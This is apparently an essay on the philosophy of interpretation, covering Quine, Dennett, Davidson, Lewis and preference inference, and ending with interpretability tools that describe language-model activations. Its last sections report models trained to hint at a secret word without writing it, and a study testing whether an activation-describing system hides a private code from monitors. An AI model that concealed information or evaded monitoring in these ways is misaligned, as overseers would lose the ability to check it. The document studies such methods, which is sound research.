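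The criticism is a bigger problem for the definition than for the thesis. If every physical fact about the actual speakers is compatible with both manuals, and only physical facts could make one of them right, then neither is uniquely right, whatever would have been true of different speakers. A stronger objection to the thesis is that physical facts aren't the only ones that count. Someone could hold that there are also facts about meaning that the physical facts don't settle. John Searle, for example, objects that each of us knows in our own case what we mean.

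### Can anything rule out the rival readings?

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that the way speakers combine words rules out translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part". Suppose speakers combine "gavagai" with a word that seems to mean "white". If "gavagai" referred to rabbit parts, they should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If they accept it only when the whole rabbit is white, then "gavagai" seems to refer to whole rabbits.

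A defender of the rabbit-part reading can change the translation of "white" to "part of a white animal". But the speakers also call huts and stones white, so the new translation must cover these too, and every other word that combines with "gavagai" may need a similar change. Evans thought that a theory of meaning should explain how speakers understand new combinations of words, and each of these changes makes that explanation worse.

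Christopher Hookway and others have defended Quine by saying that a translator can always find further repairs, however odd. Quine had already discussed attempts to settle the reference of "gavagai" by clever questioning. He said that they could reveal at most which set of analytical hypotheses would work out most naturally, and he saw no real difference between calling that a discovery and calling it a practical reason for choosing. Evans has the stronger position if the simpler theory describes how the speakers actually produce and understand sentences, because its simplicity is then evidence about them as well as a convenience for the translator, but nothing in their outward behaviour could establish that the theory does describe this.

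Evans's argument is also weaker against the shifted cities than against rabbit parts. A rabbit has many parts, so the translator must adjust "white", "two" and "the same" one by one, with no guarantee that the adjustments will work together. The shift between cities is one-to-one and applies to every name and predicate at once, so every sentence built from them keeps its truth value without further adjustment.

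Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and thinks the degree is probably not very high. He complains that Quine never says exactly what counts as evidence for a translation manual. Quine sometimes speaks as if a manual is correct when it makes conversation go smoothly. As a counterexample, Bostrom imagines a translation program that works perfectly except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very useful, since anyone could delete the extra words, but all its translations would be wrong.

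Elsewhere Quine says that the linguist has to weigh strange beliefs against a strange grammar, and that no rule tells him how. Bostrom replies that there is a rule. The linguist should count all the evidence and attribute to the speakers the beliefs and meanings that are psychologically plausible for them. This would eliminate many translation manuals. Quine could accept that, because he claims only that two manuals may still be equally good, and better than the rest, after all the evidence is in. He also agrees that indeterminacy comes in degrees, since he says that translations can diverge less when a sentence is more firmly linked to what speakers perceive. But even a small degree of indeterminacy would matter for R if it left open the choice between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts.

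Children seem to offer a simpler refutation, because they hear "rabbit" when rabbits are present and learn what it means. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, modelled an ideal learner mathematically. Each time the learner hears a word, it considers a set of possible meanings, which may be infinite, and keeps only those that have come up every time. They proved that the learner can identify the right meaning in a finite time if it has even a very weak way of ranking the candidates by plausibility.

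In the basic version of the model, every wrong meaning must have some chance of not coming up when the learner hears the word. A learner can eliminate "grass" because it sometimes hears "rabbit" where there is no grass, but it can't eliminate "undetached rabbit part" this way, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. Blythe and colleagues accept that no amount of experience can separate two meanings that always apply together, and they take this to have been Quine's real point. A child who finds whole animals more plausible will settle on rabbits, as other children do. But the model also assumes that the word has one true meaning, which is what Quine denies. A child who settled on rabbit parts, and adjusted "two" and "the same" to match, would talk exactly like the others, so nobody would correct her.

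### A network in place of the speaker

Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that neural networks face Quine's problem when they learn. He compares the linguist who can't tell what "gavagai" refers to with an image classifier that came to treat snowy landscapes as pictures of wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. But the classifier's confusion is easier to detect than a difference between Quine's rival translations. We can test the classifier on a photograph of a wolf on grass, whereas no photograph could separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts.

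A language model trained only on text is a harder case than Quine's speaker in one respect. The linguist and the speaker see the same rabbit, which lets the linguist begin by translating observation sentences, his one secure starting point. The model has never seen a rabbit. We could still define a kind of stimulus meaning for it, as the class of texts after which it would answer "yes" to "Is there a rabbit?", but this would connect words only with other words.

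The case is easier in another respect, because researchers can inspect every state inside the model. Quine did not want his linguist to look inside the speaker's head, even if he could, because he was interested in public language and thought that each person's nervous system reaches the same public usage by its own route. That reason does not apply to R, which is part of one model's internal route from input to output. But Quine also doubted that every distinction we can put into words has a mechanism behind it, and that doubt applies to R as much as to a brain. Inspecting the network may reveal a fact that makes "rabbit" right and "undetached rabbit part" wrong, or it may only give the linguist more to translate.

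## What does Dennett offer in place of a hidden fact about content?

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher, accepted Quine's thesis that translation is indeterminate, but he didn't conclude that talk of beliefs is empty. We often predict people's behaviour by working out what they believe and want, and most of our predictions are right. Dennett thought this success showed that beliefs are real enough, even if no further fact in the head makes one attribution of beliefs the correct one.

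### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. One way is to take the *physical stance*, which means finding out the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of the player's last move through the circuits to the computer's reply. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to track. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.

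A player who knows the program can take the *design stance* and work out the reply by following the program's instructions. She can ignore what the parts are made of, as long as each part works as designed.

By 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict in this way. An opponent does better with the *intentional stance*. She treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and she expects it to make the best move available. This is riskier than the design stance, because the prediction can fail if the program is poor, not only if the machine breaks down. But it narrows the options quickly. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that a typical position allows very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

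The same method works for people and animals. The interpreter decides to treat something as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. She predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do. If a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right, we suppose that it believes they are there, wants to eat and wants to avoid the cat, so we expect it to go right.

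Dennett adds rules for choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute. The interpreter should attribute belief in all the truths that matter to the agent and that its experience has made available. A man in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but he probably has no belief about it because he doesn't care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. Someone may wrongly believe that there's a snake on a barstool because she rightly believes that she seems to see one. The basic desires are for things like survival, food and comfort, and the other desires are mostly for things the agent thinks will help it get these. Following a form of the rule of charity, the interpreter first assumes that the agent is perfectly rational, then lowers her estimate of its rationality when it makes mistakes.

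### What makes something a believer

In 1971, Dennett claimed only that it is useful to treat a chess computer *as if* it had beliefs. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he went further and said that all there is to being a believer is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. On this view, to believe a particular proposition is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

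This account seems to count too many things as believers. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answers that we already knew it wouldn't move, so attributing a belief and a desire to it adds no predictive power. With people and chess computers, the intentional stance gives us predictions that we couldn't get in any other practical way.

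Dennett argues that we are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. He considers an example suggested by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict every human movement by calculating what the particles will do. They might not need the intentional stance, but it would be strange if we had beliefs from our own point of view and none from theirs. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can calculate the movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians don't see what these have in common.

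Dennett applies the same idea to states inside a system. We might call one state of a simple thermostat a belief that the room is too cold, but the same state would regulate the water level if we connected the device to a water tank. With each addition to the device, such as a camera, some knowledge of geography or the ability to buy its own fuel, there are fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. Dennett thinks that this eventually leaves only one interpretation in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

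For Dennett, an internal state can represent something only through its role in regulating the behaviour of the whole system. On this view, the pattern R stands for rabbits if it has that role in the best interpretation of the language model. The model might believe that rabbits dig burrows without having a separate internal pattern for that belief. Dennett treats it as a further empirical question whether the pattern in a believer's behaviour comes from a similar pattern inside.

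### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's claim that the Martians miss a pattern depends on the pattern being real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he takes his test for this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Suppose a picture is made of 900 black or white dots. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. The picture has a real pattern if some shorter description would also reproduce it exactly, even if nobody can find that description. Otherwise, the picture is random.

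Dennett's picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, but random noise has changed some of them. We can describe the picture by sending the rule and then listing the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, since ten binary digits have 1,024 combinations. Calling the whole picture "F" and sending one letter wouldn't shorten the description, because a system with a name for every possible picture of this size would need names 900 bits long.

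Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who see different patterns in the same dots. Jones uses the simple rule and treats every exception as noise. Brown has found some regularity in that noise, so his rule is more complicated but has fewer exceptions. With invented figures, their descriptions might compare like this:

| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the rule | 40 bits | 200 bits |
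| Exceptions | 45 dots (5%) | 18 dots (2%) |
| Listing the exceptions | 450 bits | 180 bits |
| Total | 490 bits | 380 bits |

Both descriptions are much shorter than 900 bits, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. Brown's gives the shorter exact copy, so he might say his pattern is *more* real, but Jones's can earn more money. Suppose they bet on further dots, at even odds and a dollar a time, and their error rates stay the same. In 100 bets, Jones makes $90 and Brown makes $96. If Brown's rule takes twice as long to apply, Jones can place 200 bets in the same time and make $180. Dennett thinks the better choice depends on how quickly we need an answer and how serious an error would be.

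### Two readings of Ella

In the dots example, Brown's rule is better for anyone who has enough time and wants accuracy, so there isn't yet a tie. Dennett then turns to a woman called Ella, whose beliefs and desires Jones and Brown interpret differently. Suppose each makes the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about her. They agree on 920, and 900 of these come true. They disagree on the other 80, and each is right about 40 times. Each is therefore wrong about 60 times in total, and neither can find a pattern in his errors that would help him improve.

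One of the disagreements might be momentous, with Brown predicting that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicting that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he always expected to make, even though it seems that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Brown does the same when he wrongly predicts what Ella will order for dinner. Dennett admits that a close look at Ella just before her death would have favoured Brown, but this would mean leaving the intentional stance for physical or design details, which both men ignore to make practical predictions.

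Dennett concludes that Ella's behaviour could contain two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact that makes one of them her real beliefs. That doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. If someone can defend an interpretation only by saying that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, we should reject it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. Dennett thinks this makes indeterminacy look too harmless, because Jones and Brown sometimes make different bets. The case also differs from Quine's, where both translation manuals fit everything the speakers would say, because each interpretation of Ella gets some of her behaviour wrong. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett even says that Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do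 with any serious interest of Dennett's.

A critic can reply that both interpretations are imperfect and that a third would do better. Dennett agrees that this will often be true, but sees no reason why it must always be. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* mentions a proof by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield that the optimal pattern in a process is essentially unique, and leaves open what this means for Quine and Dennett. The proof doesn't rule out a tie between Jones's and Brown's interpretations, because it concerns patterns that give the best possible predictions, whereas Jones and Brown both accept some errors to keep their interpretations manageable.

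### Why Dennett is still a realist

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are points and not pieces of matter. He contrasts centres of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He says we call centres of gravity real because they help us describe real forces, and that beliefs are real in a similar way because they help us describe real patterns in behaviour.

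Jerry Fodor held a stronger view than Dennett's, that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Richard Rorty thought that even the patterns exist only for the people who see them. Dennett replies to Rorty that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but although people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, nobody has done so by betting on them. When two interpretations work equally well, that is also an objective fact, so Dennett can deny that either is uniquely right without giving up realism.

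### The two-bitser

In 1987, Dennett applied the same reasoning to a single internal state, the accepting state of the drinks machine that goes from the United States to Panama. He called the machine a two-bitser, after "two bits", American slang for a quarter. He asked what the state means on the machine's first day in Panama. If the owner of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it can detect Panama's quarter-balboas, the state means that a quarter-balboa is present. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing until someone puts the machine to use.

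Fodor and John Searle would accept this for drinks machines but not for people. Suppose someone secretly takes a man to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species, which Dennett calls schmorses. When the man sees one, he may have the false belief that it is a horse or the true belief that it is a schmorse. Believers in original content think there is a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the man's case is no different in kind from the machine's, and that once we have considered what his state does and what it is for, there is nothing further to find out.

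Dennett imagines a woman who wants to see the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect her body while she hibernates. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and negotiate with other robots, and it might even develop goals that conflict with hers. People who think that artefacts have only derived content must say the same of this robot, however clever it is. But natural selection shaped human beings as machines for preserving genes, so Dennett argues that our content is derived too. Philosophers who want to treat computers and minds alike usually argue instead that a computer's content isn't derived, as Nanay (2006) notes.

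A believer in original content can reply that the robot's designer had intentions and natural selection has none, so the two cases may not be alike. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing. He concludes that there is no original text in which our thoughts' real meanings are written. But his opponent could say that if selection represents nothing, we can't have derived our content from it. The robot story doesn't settle this dispute, but it does show that being an artefact is a poor reason to deny that something has content of its own, unless we can explain why a history of design matters so much.

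### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves as if it has beliefs but doesn't seem to have any. Its programmers list every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would pass for a person for an hour, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking.

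One reply is that nobody could build such a list. Suppose a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, and a conversation has 30 turns. The list would have to cover 10<sup>90</sup> sequences of remarks, but the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Dennett argues similarly that a brain must have some economical way of representing things, because a small increase in what a system must handle tends to increase its complexity enormously. Good conversation is therefore strong evidence of a suitable internal organisation.

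Block's objection is about what belief *is*, so it doesn't matter that the universe is too small to hold his machine. If believing consists only in being predictable from the intentional stance, the machine would have beliefs if it existed. The size limit would be a good answer to someone who suspected an actual chatbot of being a giant list.

Dennett could accept that the machine would have beliefs, or he could require believers to produce their behaviour in the right way. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body by using a vast list of what a typical person would do. Byrne isn't convinced that this body would lack beliefs, but he says that if the mechanism matters, we can let the interpreter know about it. This is a sensible way to keep the idea that content depends on the best interpretation, but it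 gives up Dennett's claim that predictability is all there is to belief.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

Suppose Ella has a belief only because Brown attributes it to her. Brown's attribution is also a thought, so someone else must attribute that thought to him, and so on without end. If Ella interprets Brown in return, the explanation is circular. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes this complaint from Williams, who thinks it would be bizarre to explain what beliefs are by appealing to an interpreter's projects and beliefs.

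Dennett doesn't need an actual interpreter, because he says the intentional stance would work whether or not anyone took it. So we might say that Ella believes whatever an ideal interpreter, with all the relevant evidence, would attribute to her. But Byrne points out that this still explains her beliefs by what someone else would believe. He concludes that such a principle, even if true, can't tell us what facts about content consist in.

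An ideal standard without any interpreter does stop the regress. An interpretation is an assignment of contents to states, and it can exist without anyone thinking of it. Given a rule for getting from beliefs and desires to actions, each interpretation yields predictions. The number of correct predictions and the simplicity of the interpretation do not depend on what anyone thinks. Ella then believes whatever the best interpretation assigns to her. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar approach. As Byrne explains, Lewis asked how the other facts *determine* what someone believes, not how an observer could find out.

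We still need a reason to use this standard and not another. If the reason is only that it suits our interests, content depends on interpreters again. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that the right interpretation of a lion should reflect what matters to the lion, not to us. Following John Hawthorne, it relies only on an interest in truth, which all agents share because anyone who wants to know whether something is so wants to know whether it is true. The paper accepts that its account is circular, since it uses the idea of truth to explain content. That may disappoint anyone who hoped to explain content in purely physical terms, but it doesn't make one person's beliefs depend on another's.

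### Can we deny facts about content?

In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian argued that we can't coherently deny that there are facts about content. Suppose we say that all statements about content are false. A statement can be false only if it has content, because otherwise it makes no claim. So if nothing has content, those statements aren't false.

Boghossian rejects the alternative view that statements about content are neither true nor false, in the way that some philosophers think "Cheating is wrong" only expresses disapproval. He argues that this view divides statements that can be true from statements that can't, and that the division makes sense only if truth is a real property. But whether a statement is true depends partly on what it says, so if there is no fact about what it says, there is no fact about whether it is true. The view therefore implies both that truth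 is a real property and that it isn't.

Michael Devitt and others objected that Boghossian begs the question, because a sceptic could give up the ordinary ideas of truth and content and state their view in other terms. That may be possible, but the sceptic has to say what those terms are.

Dennett has an easier reply, because he doesn't deny that there are facts about content. He says that Ella has beliefs, and denies only that some deeper fact makes one of her two best interpretations the correct one. He can say the same about his own words. Suppose his words have several equally good interpretations, but each of his sentences is true in the same situations on all of them, as in Putnam's example of the cat and the cherries. His thesis is then true on all of the interpretations or on none. If the situations in which his sentences are true varied between interpretations, his thesis might be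 true on one and false on another. This would be awkward for him, but it isn't the contradiction Boghossian finds in denying all facts about content.

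## Do the rules of good interpretation pick out one interpretation?

Dennett allowed that two interpretations of Ella might tie for best. How often such ties occur depends on the rules for ranking interpretations. If the only rule is to predict behaviour, there will be many ties, but further rules might break them. The American philosophers Donald Davidson (1917–2003) and David Lewis (1941–2001) proposed the rules that most later work starts from.

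### Three versions of radical interpretation

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked what an observer could know that would let her understand a speaker if she started with no knowledge of his language or beliefs. Her evidence is which sentences he holds true and in what circumstances. She might notice, for instance, that he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby.

This doesn't give her the meaning directly, because which sentences the man holds true depends both on what they mean and on what he believes. "Es regnet" might mean that it is raining, and he is good at noticing rain, or it might mean that it is snowing, and he mistakes rain for snow. Davidson's solution is the rule of charity, which has the interpreter assume that the man is mostly right about his surroundings and work out the meanings from there.

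Lewis replied in 1974 with a paper of the same title. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence, but Lewis asks how *all* the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, determine what he believes, desires and means. As *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* explains, Lewis's version also covers creatures without a language, whereas Davidson thought that only speakers have beliefs.

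Chalmers proposes a third version for AI systems. It starts from the computational facts about a neural network (its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment. Lewis said that interpreting Karl from complete information was not a real-life task, but Chalmers thinks it comes much closer to one when the subject is a neural network. He adds that nobody has a complete theory of which facts give a state its content, and without one, even a full record of the network doesn't yield an interpretation.

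### Rules for choosing an interpretation

Philosophers disagree about what charity requires. On one version, the interpreter should make as many of the speaker's beliefs true as possible. On another, the principle of humanity, which Byrne takes from Simon Blackburn, she should make the speaker as intelligible as possible. Suppose someone sees a convincing fake rabbit and says "There's a rabbit." An interpreter who wants to maximise truth has a reason to translate "rabbit" as "rabbit or convincing fake". She can translate it simply as "rabbit" if her aim is to make the speaker intelligible, because anyone in his position would have made the same mistake.

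The interpreter should also treat the person as rational, as Dennett recommends, and prefer the simpler of two interpretations that fit equally well.

Lewis added a preference for natural properties. Electrons all share negative charge, but things that are either electrons or teaspoons may have nothing interesting in common. Lewis held that physics discovers the perfectly natural properties, and that other properties are natural to a lesser degree. On his view, when two interpretations are otherwise equally good, the one whose properties are more natural is correct. This would rule out the reading on which "Paris" refers to Rome, because the predicates in that reading need long, artificial definitions.

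But people rarely talk about things that are natural by the standards of physics. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports an example from Noam Chomsky. The liquid in the sea contains far more of other chemicals than a cup of tea does, yet we call it water and don't call tea water. What we count as water seems to depend on human interests. Physical naturalness also wouldn't help much in choosing between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". Defining "rabbit" in terms of particles would take an enormous formula, and defining "undetached rabbit part" would take only a few more symbols, so the two are almost equally unnatural.

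A defender of Lewis could measure naturalness by any successful science. Biologists make many generalisations about rabbits and few about undetached rabbit parts as such. This gives a better reason to prefer "rabbit", but it doesn't explain how "tea" gets its meaning.

### What does Anna want?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a case in which an interpreter has to work out only what someone wants and how rationally she pursues it. They represent her wants by a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible action in each situation. They represent everything else about her decisions, including all her biases, by a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. They assume that the interpreter already knows her whole policy, meaning what she does in every situation, so watching her for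 longer can't help.

Suppose Anna takes her umbrella on rainy mornings, except that she leaves it at home when she is late. On dry mornings she never takes it. At least five readings fit:

| Reading | What Anna wants | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | To have the umbrella when it rains, and only then | Does what she wants, but forgets the umbrella when late |
| Reversed | To have the umbrella when it is dry, and only then | Does what she wants least, but forgets the umbrella when late |
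| Always right | Exactly what she does, including going without the umbrella when it rains and she is late | Does what she wants most |
| Always wrong | The opposite of whatever she does | Does what she wants least |
| Rote | Nothing | Follows a fixed list of actions |

The always-right reading assigns 1 to the action that Anna takes in each situation and 0 to the alternative. If she picks the action with the highest number, she behaves as she actually does. The always-wrong reading negates these numbers, so her action gets −1 and the alternative 0, and she picks the lowest. The rote reading assigns 0 to everything. Any policy has these three readings, and any reward function fits any policy if the planner ignores it.

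The strange readings are almost as simple as any reading can be, if we follow Armstrong and Mindermann and measure a reading's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any reading into a program for Anna's policy, so no reading can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy can also be turned into the always-right, always-wrong or rote reading by adding a few short instructions. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits and no conversion adds more than 100. Every reading then takes at least 999,900 bits, and these three take at most 1,000,100, which puts them within 200 bits of the simplest possible reading.

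The reversed reading is about as simple as the sensible one, since it needs only two more instructions, one to reverse what Anna wants and one to reverse how she acts on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible reading of a real person is considerably more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible reading also depends on judgements about which actions are mistakes, and these vary between cultures and even within one person. Even if Armstrong and Mindermann are wrong about this, the sensible reading still has a rival, because the reversed reading is about as simple.

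Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible reading has a program one character long. They therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions are short, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

### Which extra assumptions would help?

If simplicity doesn't select the sensible reading, the interpreter needs further assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and say that the interpreter can't learn them from observation alone. They think people must share some of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants. AI researchers commonly assume that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and make random errors. This rules out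 the reading on which Anna always acts against her wishes, but it can also mislead the interpreter, because Anna makes a systematic error, forgetting the umbrella every time she is late.

Charity, too, counts against the reversed and always-wrong readings. But an interpreter who only tries to make Anna as rational as possible should prefer the always-right reading to the sensible one, because the always-right reading turns her one mistake into something she wanted. To choose the sensible reading, the interpreter must also find it implausible that someone would want to get wet exactly when she is late. That judgement depends on what people tend to want, so it is less reliable for a language model, which might have goals that no person has.

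Some of the assumptions may be part of what we mean by "desire". Chalmers suggests that a system that desires something will act in ways it believes will bring it about, and that this is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are. If so, nothing that the always-wrong reading calls a desire works as one. This seems to be the best reply to the readings on which Anna acts against her wishes, but it doesn't decide between the always-right and sensible readings, since she mostly does what she wants on both.

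### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson was not troubled by the ties that remain between rival interpretations after the interpreter has applied all the rules, because he thought such interpretations were like different temperature scales. Suppose the temperature on three days is 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, which is 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. On both scales the third day is the hottest, and the second rise is twice as large as the first. But 20 is twice 10 and 68 is not twice 50, so it isn't a fact about the weather that the second day was twice as hot as the first. The facts about temperature are what all the good scales have in common, and in the same way, the facts about someone's mind are what all the best interpretations of that person have in common.

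This works well for some ties. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that adding the same number to all of Anna's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which action is best. Interpreters whose figures differ only in this way agree about everything she prefers. It can also work for some trade-offs between belief and meaning. If a man calls a hare a rabbit, one interpreter may say that he has mistaken it for a rabbit, and another that he uses "rabbit" for hares too. If nothing else he would say or do favours either account, they may be describing one habit in two ways.

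The comparison also partly answers the question about the pattern R. Suppose the best interpretations of R are "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". Rabbits and their undetached parts always occur together, so the two interpretations agree about which situations R fits. That part of R's content would be determinate, but the finer difference between the interpretations, which Frege cared about, would not.

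Davidson's comparison fails if one interpreter takes Ella to believe that it is raining and another takes her to believe that it is not. The Celsius and Fahrenheit figures are both correct, but if it is raining, one of these beliefs is true and the other false, so the interpreters disagree about whether Ella is mistaken. They agree only that she has some belief about whether it is raining.

If one interpreter says that Ella "believes that it is raining", the other says that she "believes that it is not raining", and both use English in the same way, they disagree. A follower of Davidson then has to say that Ella doesn't determinately have either belief. Someone might reply that the two reports could mean the same thing, because a scale can run backwards. On the scale that Anders Celsius first used, water boiled at 0 degrees and froze at 100. But if the reports do mean the same thing, the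 interpreters differ only in how they use English, and could convert one set of reports into the other.

Charity stops this from happening to all of Ella's beliefs at once, because an interpreter who reversed them all would count her as wrong about almost everything she sees. It could still happen with beliefs that are remote from observation, like those of Quine's foreign physicist. Byrne suggests that an interpreter faced with a tie should report an indeterminate belief, and report the same for any physical duplicate of the person in identical surroundings.

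### Does anyone have to judge?

The phrase "best interpretation" can suggest that somebody has to decide which interpretation is best. Byrne criticises the view that a person believes whatever an ideal interpreter would attribute to them. He compares it with the view that something is morally good exactly when an ideally impartial observer would judge it good. Both views make the facts depend on judgement, though not on any actual person's judgement.

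Byrne argues against the view with an example. You are walking alone in a forest when you glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You think "a rabbit", give no sign of having seen it, and soon forget it. You believed that a rabbit was there, and you might have told a hunter if you had met one. But an interpreter who had watched everything you actually did would have no reason to attribute that belief to you. Byrne also imagines believers who emit rays that confuse anyone trying to interpret them. They would have beliefs even though a nearby interpreter would get them wrong.

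Objective interpretationism handles both cases easily, because it leaves out the judge. An interpretation has to explain, among other facts, what you would have told a hunter, even if nobody could find this out. The rays affect what an interpreter thinks without affecting how well an interpretation explains the facts. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* similarly argues that there is no principled limit on which facts are relevant. If some creatures could see ultraviolet light, a correct interpretation would describe them as seeing ultraviolet colours that human eyes can't detect.

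The objective view needs a standard for interpretations, though not a judge. Anna's case shows that this standard must include more than predictive success and simplicity. If part of it varied between cultures, two communities could attribute different desires to Anna, and each would be correct by its own standard. A defender of objective interpretationism would have to explain why one of these standards is the right one. It is easier to justify including the link between desire and action, which may be part of the concept of desire, than assumptions about which desires are normal.

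### Networks that describe activations in words

Chalmers has proposed thought logging, a practical form of radical interpretation. A thought logger would use the computational facts about an AI system to produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. The list could be infinite, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so the logger would have to select the active or most important attitudes.

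Nobody has built a full thought logger, but researchers have trained language models to describe other models' activations in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended LatentQA, a method from 2024. Their oracle is a language model that receives a target model's activations and a written question about them. They trained it on about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions and exercises in predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

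They then tested it on facts that researchers had planted in the target models. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. When given activations from a text containing only a person's name, the oracles got about 14% of these facts right for the openly available models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

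Here the researchers check descriptions against the facts they trained the model on. This is a fairly good standard, but training a model on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. The models trained on facts about invented people answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones. If an oracle gives a wrong answer about such a model, the oracle may have misread a belief, or the model may have no stable belief to read.

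The oracles also guess often, because they aren't trained to express doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) mentions tests in which about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target's knowledge.

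*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need known answers. One network, the verbaliser, writes a description of an activation, and a second network, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that lead to close reconstructions. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy, the systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

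Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this to the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, using Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, turned both versions of it into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings, so the description had evidently captured something that affects what the model writes.

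But a close reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. If the verbaliser wrote "mouse" for rabbits and "rabbit" for mice, and the reconstructor had learned the same code, the reconstructions would be just as good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to the activation. The ordinary English comes from an earlier stage of training, in which both networks learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations.

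Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for a private code in one released system and didn't find one. Rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference to the reconstruction. He then used the reconstructor to choose between true and false descriptions. This method picked the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. He also tested false descriptions that differed from the true one in a single claim. These should have been easy to reject, because anyone could check the claim against the text, but the method picked the true description only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result could be chance.

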